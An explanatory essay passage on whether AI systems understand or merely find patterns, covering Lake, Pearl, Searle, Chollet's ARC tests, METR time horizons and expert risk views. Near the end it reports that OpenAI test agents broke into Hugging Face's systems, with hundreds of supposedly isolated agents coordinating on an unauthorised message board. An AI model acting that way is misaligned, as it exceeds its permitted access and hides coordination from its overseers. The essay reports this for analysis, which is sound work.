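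Lake and colleagues give Frostbite as one example, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A neural network called DQN played it for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. The researchers add that a person who knows the game can immediately play for a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while DQN would have needed retraining.

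Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017), then mostly at the AI company DeepMind, replied in *Building Machines That Learn and Think for Themselves*. They largely accepted the list of abilities but argued that a system should learn them, with as little as possible built in by hand. If they are right, a system could get its models by finding the right patterns, so pattern-finding and model-building aren't alternatives. The second step would then be true of the dog network but false of some other trained systems.

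Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, raises a more formal objection. In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, he described the achievements of deep learning as "just curve fitting". *The Book of Why* (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is about association, or what we can infer about one thing from observing another. The middle is about the effects of actions, and the highest is about what would have happened if something had been different.

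Kenyon's shiny dog tags make the difference between the lower two levels easy to calculate. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of dogs and cats, and 90 per cent of the dogs wear tags but only 10 per cent of the cats do. Then

$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{tag}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

If someone instead puts a tag on an animal chosen at random, it is still as likely to be a cat as a dog:

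$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{do}(\text{tag})) = 0.5$$

Pearl's "do" marks an action rather than an observation. A network that fits the photographs perfectly correctly estimates how likely an animal seen with a tag is to be a dog, but the photographs alone don't determine how likely an animal is to be a dog if someone puts a tag on it. We know that tags don't turn cats into dogs because we know something about tags and animals beyond how often they appear together in the photographs.

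This limit comes from the kind of data, so it applies to any learner. A system that could put tags on animals and observe the results would be collecting data at the second level, and a curve fitted to those results would describe the effects of its actions. Text also contains many reports of what happened when people acted, but learning these reports doesn't guarantee correct predictions about a new action, as the models' uneven scores on the ball-and-bucket test show. Pearl's argument applies most clearly to the dog classifier, because it never acts and receives no reports of what happens when others do.

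### The Chinese Room

John Searle would deny that even a system with excellent causal models understands anything simply by running a program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters, and passes out answers that a native speaker could have written, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concludes that running a program is never sufficient for understanding.

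The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and characters understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this begs the question, because the process the man carries out could involve understanding even if he has no sense of it. We have no experience of anyone memorising a rulebook of that size, so our intuitions about the case may be unreliable.

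Others suggest connecting the program to a camera, so that the symbol for "dog" has some link with dogs. Searle thinks this changes nothing because the camera only supplies more symbols. A classifier does receive a photograph as a list of numbers, but the brain also receives only signals from the optic nerve. Searle replies that brains have causal powers that a program lacks, but he doesn't describe them in detail.

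Experiments on dog networks have no bearing on this dispute, because Searle's conclusion would be the same for a classifier that never made a mistake and could recognise every object on Earth. His argument also doesn't support the fourth step of the popular argument. Searle describes the room's answers as being as good as a native speaker's. If he is right, a system could plan, persuade and write software as well as any person without understanding anything, and its lack of understanding would not make the people affected by its actions any safer.

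### More than one kind of understanding

Researchers don't agree on what would count as understanding in today's models. *The Debate over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language processing, in which 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense and 49 per cent disagreed.

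Mitchell and Krakauer think the question may be badly posed. People understand with compact concepts and causal models, partly because they have limited memory and few examples to learn from. Large models can draw on statistical relationships in more text than anyone could read. Drawing on these relationships may be a different kind of understanding, better for some problems and worse for others. Mitchell and Krakauer call for a science that compares the two kinds.

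On their view, the second step of the popular argument becomes "finding patterns is not human understanding", which is easier to defend. But the fourth step must then be that only human understanding can lead to a dangerous general intelligence, and it is hard to see why that would be true.

### What dog classifiers can tell us about other systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, gives some of the best reasons for extending lessons from image classifiers to AI in general. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten problems with deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its limited ability to transfer what it has learned, its difficulty in telling causes from correlations and its unreliability in unfamiliar situations. Marcus recommended combining neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols according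 to explicit rules, as algebra and ordinary software do, rather than concluding that machines can't be intelligent.

Some of these weaknesses persist in much larger systems. The wrong answers about five-legged dogs look a lot like shortcuts, and Udandarao and colleagues' results suggest that CLIP also depends heavily on what its training data covered.

The classifier itself has other limits. It can only choose from a fixed list of answers, whereas a language model can write any sentence. Once trained, the classifier doesn't learn from its input, but a language model can pick up a new rule from a few examples in a question and apply it without any change to its weights. The classifier also processes each image only once, while a language model can produce intermediate steps, check them, and write and run a program.

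That last ability makes the third step hard to defend. When a trained network writes rules, runs them as code and uses the output, the complete system is doing more than matching surface cues. This holds whichever side one takes in Marcus's dispute with his critics. They can say that learning was enough to produce symbolic reasoning, while Marcus can say that the code supplies the component he had been asking for.

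### Intelligence as efficiency

Lists of what a system can do have a weakness as evidence of intelligence, because enough practice can produce a high score on almost any single task. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, therefore proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is the average, over a range of tasks, of

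$$\text{skill reached} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system practised. Priors are the useful knowledge the system had at the start, and experience is the useful information it received while learning. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, starting with priors of 0.2. If the first needed experience of 0.3, its score is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.9. If the second needed 4.3, its score is 0.1. The first system is nine times as intelligent by this measure, although the two are equally skilled.

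Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would solve the task under various conditions. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so the formula clarifies what he means but can't be used to grade real systems.

He also separates a skill from the process that acquires it. On this view, a finished dog classifier has a skill but no intelligence, however accurate it is, because it can't learn anything more. The training procedure does acquire skills, but it needs tens of thousands of labelled photographs. Reusing dog features for trucks reduces the number of truck photographs needed, but the features then count as priors, so efficiency improves less than that reduction suggests.

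One objection to Chollet's measure is that learning efficiency may not be what matters to other people. A system that needed a thousand lifetimes of data to learn each skill could do anyone's job once it had learned them all, but the measure would still rate it poorly.

### A worked puzzle

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so practising one rule thousands of times doesn't help much with the next. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that solvers start with roughly equal prior knowledge.

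Here is a small invented puzzle of the same type. The letters stand for blue, red, green and yellow, and dots are empty cells. Each output is a single cell:

$$\begin{matrix} B & B & \cdot & \cdot \\ B & \cdot & \cdot & R \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & R \end{matrix} \;\to\; B \qquad\quad \begin{matrix} \cdot & \cdot & G & G \\ Y & \cdot & G & \cdot \\ Y & \cdot & G & \cdot \end{matrix} \;\to\; G \qquad\quad \begin{matrix} B & \cdot & B & \cdot & B \\ \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ B & \cdot & R & R & R \end{matrix} \;\to\; R$$

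The solver must give the output for this grid:

$$\begin{matrix} Y & \cdot & \cdot & Y & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & G & \cdot & \cdot \\ Y & \cdot & G & G & Y \end{matrix} \;\to\; ?$$

Several rules fit the first pair, and the other two pairs eliminate most of them:

| Possible rule | First pair (B) | Second pair (G) | Third pair (R) | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour furthest to the left | B | Y, wrong | B, wrong | Y |
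| Colour touching the top edge | B | G | B, wrong | Y |
| Colour with the most cells | B | G | B, wrong | Y |
| Colour of the largest connected object | B | G | R | G |

The answer is green. The three failed rules resemble shortcuts, since each fits some of the examples but gives the wrong answer on the new grid. Infinitely many complicated rules would still fit all three pairs, so the solver must also prefer simple rules and treat touching cells as an object.

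*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver that combines a preference for simple rules with some basic knowledge of this kind. It has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the example pairs. Pattern-matchers based on that basic knowledge guide the search, so pattern-matching is part of how the solver works through a problem. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it solved 13.33 per cent at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger compare this with the leading scores from the 2025 contest, but those came from hidden puzzles, whereas developers can look at the public ones. Combined with that contest's winning neural system, the solver scored 31.53 per cent, which they give as evidence that the two approaches work better together.

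### The ARC record

Scores on the static puzzles have risen quickly. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24.03 per cent, and concludes that AI systems could still reason only in areas their training had covered. By July 2026, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The winner of the 2026 contest, which required entries to run without internet access, scored 91.25 per cent. Four teams passed 85 per cent, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

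ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation announced on 25 March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions as tests of passive intelligence and this one as a test of adapting on the fly. The score depends on both the levels completed and the number of actions taken, so it reflects how much experience the player needed, as Chollet's definition requires. The games somewhat resemble Lake and colleagues' Frostbite challenge, but the model does not get 924 hours of practice on them.

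The best score at launch was 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6, in the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). People could solve all the games. The later scores come from ARC Prize unless the table shows otherwise:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
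| Before 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December, as Faisal reports | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December, as Faisal reports | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the 7.8 per cent comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The December figures are less certain because they come second-hand from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), an article on a small technology news site.

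The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it writes. With the provider's own context management, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the standard set-up to compare companies on equal terms, and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed in it. OpenAI had already argued for using the provider's context management in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). People playing the games also remember what they were just thinking, so the second column may be at least as fair a comparison with them. But progress can be measured only by comparing figures from the same column. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*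 explains, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with its predecessor's 7.8 per cent, when the like-for-like figure was 62.7.

Astra's way of playing is better evidence about the third step than its scores are. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for them. In one game, its notes recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and an ordered plan for extending one and retracting another. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added rules for combat, a model of the moving patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This is close to what Lake and colleagues meant by building a model. It also answers part of Pearl's objection, because Astra acted and observed the results.

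Astra also needed less experience within the games than people did. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the result on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, as effectively human parity on the test.

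That comparison leaves out everything Astra learned before its first move. Its training must have included far more text, code and images than a person meets in a lifetime, and Chollet's formula counts useful knowledge of that kind against a system. The test deals with this by relying on ideas that nearly everyone already has and by keeping the scored games private. But developers can still use the public demonstration games to train models on the general format. Money also matters. The 62.7 per cent run cost $26,098. ARC Prize paid people $12.78 per attempt at a game, before bonuses, so the same amount would pay for about 2,000 human attempts.

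ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Its definition of AGI requires the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Unlike the outside world, the games have fixed rules, closed goals and no element of chance. Faisal reports that the foundation is preparing a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

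The ARC results don't establish general intelligence, but they weaken the third step of the popular argument. Anyone who still calls this pattern-finding has to include working out the hidden rules of a new game and planning with them, so saying that a system "only" finds patterns no longer rules out those abilities.

### What people are afraid of

The fourth step is about what kind of system could be dangerous, and we can learn almost nothing about that from a dog classifier. Serious worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue goals, make plans and act on them over long periods, perhaps in ways that their developers didn't intend and can't easily stop. A classifier doesn't choose or influence which photograph it is given next. It can still do damage, for example if a driverless car relies on it and it misses a pedestrian, but that damage would come from an error rather than from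 pursuing a goal.

In an agent, software gives a model a goal and a set of tools, carries out the action the model chooses, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the process. An image classifier pursues no goal itself, but it could be one of the tools in such a system.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task such systems can complete. It first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then records which ones each model completes. The original method, from Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), fits a curve of the form

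$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $p$ is the model's chance of success and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The result is $h$, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Suppose $h$ is 320 minutes and $\beta$ is 0.7. The model would then complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 80 minutes, and 20 per cent of tasks that take more than 21 hours.

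In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The figure had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

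These tasks are well defined and have a clear test of success, and people can't leave a model alone for 16 hours if it succeeds half the time. The measurements don't show what a model would do with goals of its own. They do show that models' ability to complete long tasks has grown quickly while researchers were still arguing about whether the models understand anything.

AI systems can also cause harm whether or not they understand what they are doing in Searle's sense. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face the previous month, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined in and exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised.

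A sceptic can fairly answer that the incident does not prove general intelligence, because computer worms have broken into networks for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. But the same example undermines the fourth step, because it shows that a system can do harm without understanding. Poor understanding could even make matters worse. A system that relies on a shortcut will pursue the wrong thing when the shortcut fails, and an agent can do more harm by acting on that mistake than a classifier can.

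### Where the experts disagree

Experts' views on whether AI understands don't neatly match their views on whether to fear it. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop convolutional networks, comes closest to the popular view. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published by the French outlet Alliancy in September 2026, reports that he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But he favours another kind of trained neural network, one that learns to predict how the world changes. He objects to a particular way of finding patterns, not to the idea that a machine could learn to be intelligent by finding them.

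In September 2026, Marcus disputed that Astra was a general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. He has also campaigned for strict regulation of AI for years, and in 2023 signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. He evidently thinks these systems can be both unreliable and dangerous.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the second step, arguing that predicting the next word very well requires understanding what the text is about. In December 2024, he told BBC Radio 4 that he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within about thirty years. This estimate is a personal judgement, and no experiment on present systems could confirm it.

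Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is more concerned with agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) recommend building systems that explain and predict but have no goals and take no actions. If they are right, a machine could understand a great deal and still be fairly safe, whereas the popular argument assumes that understanding is what would make AI dangerous.

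Forecasts also depend on what people mean by general intelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of such a system by 2050 at about 40 per cent.

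The panel answered in April and May 2026, when the best published scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still around 0.5 per cent. The institute has since written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating the pace of progress.
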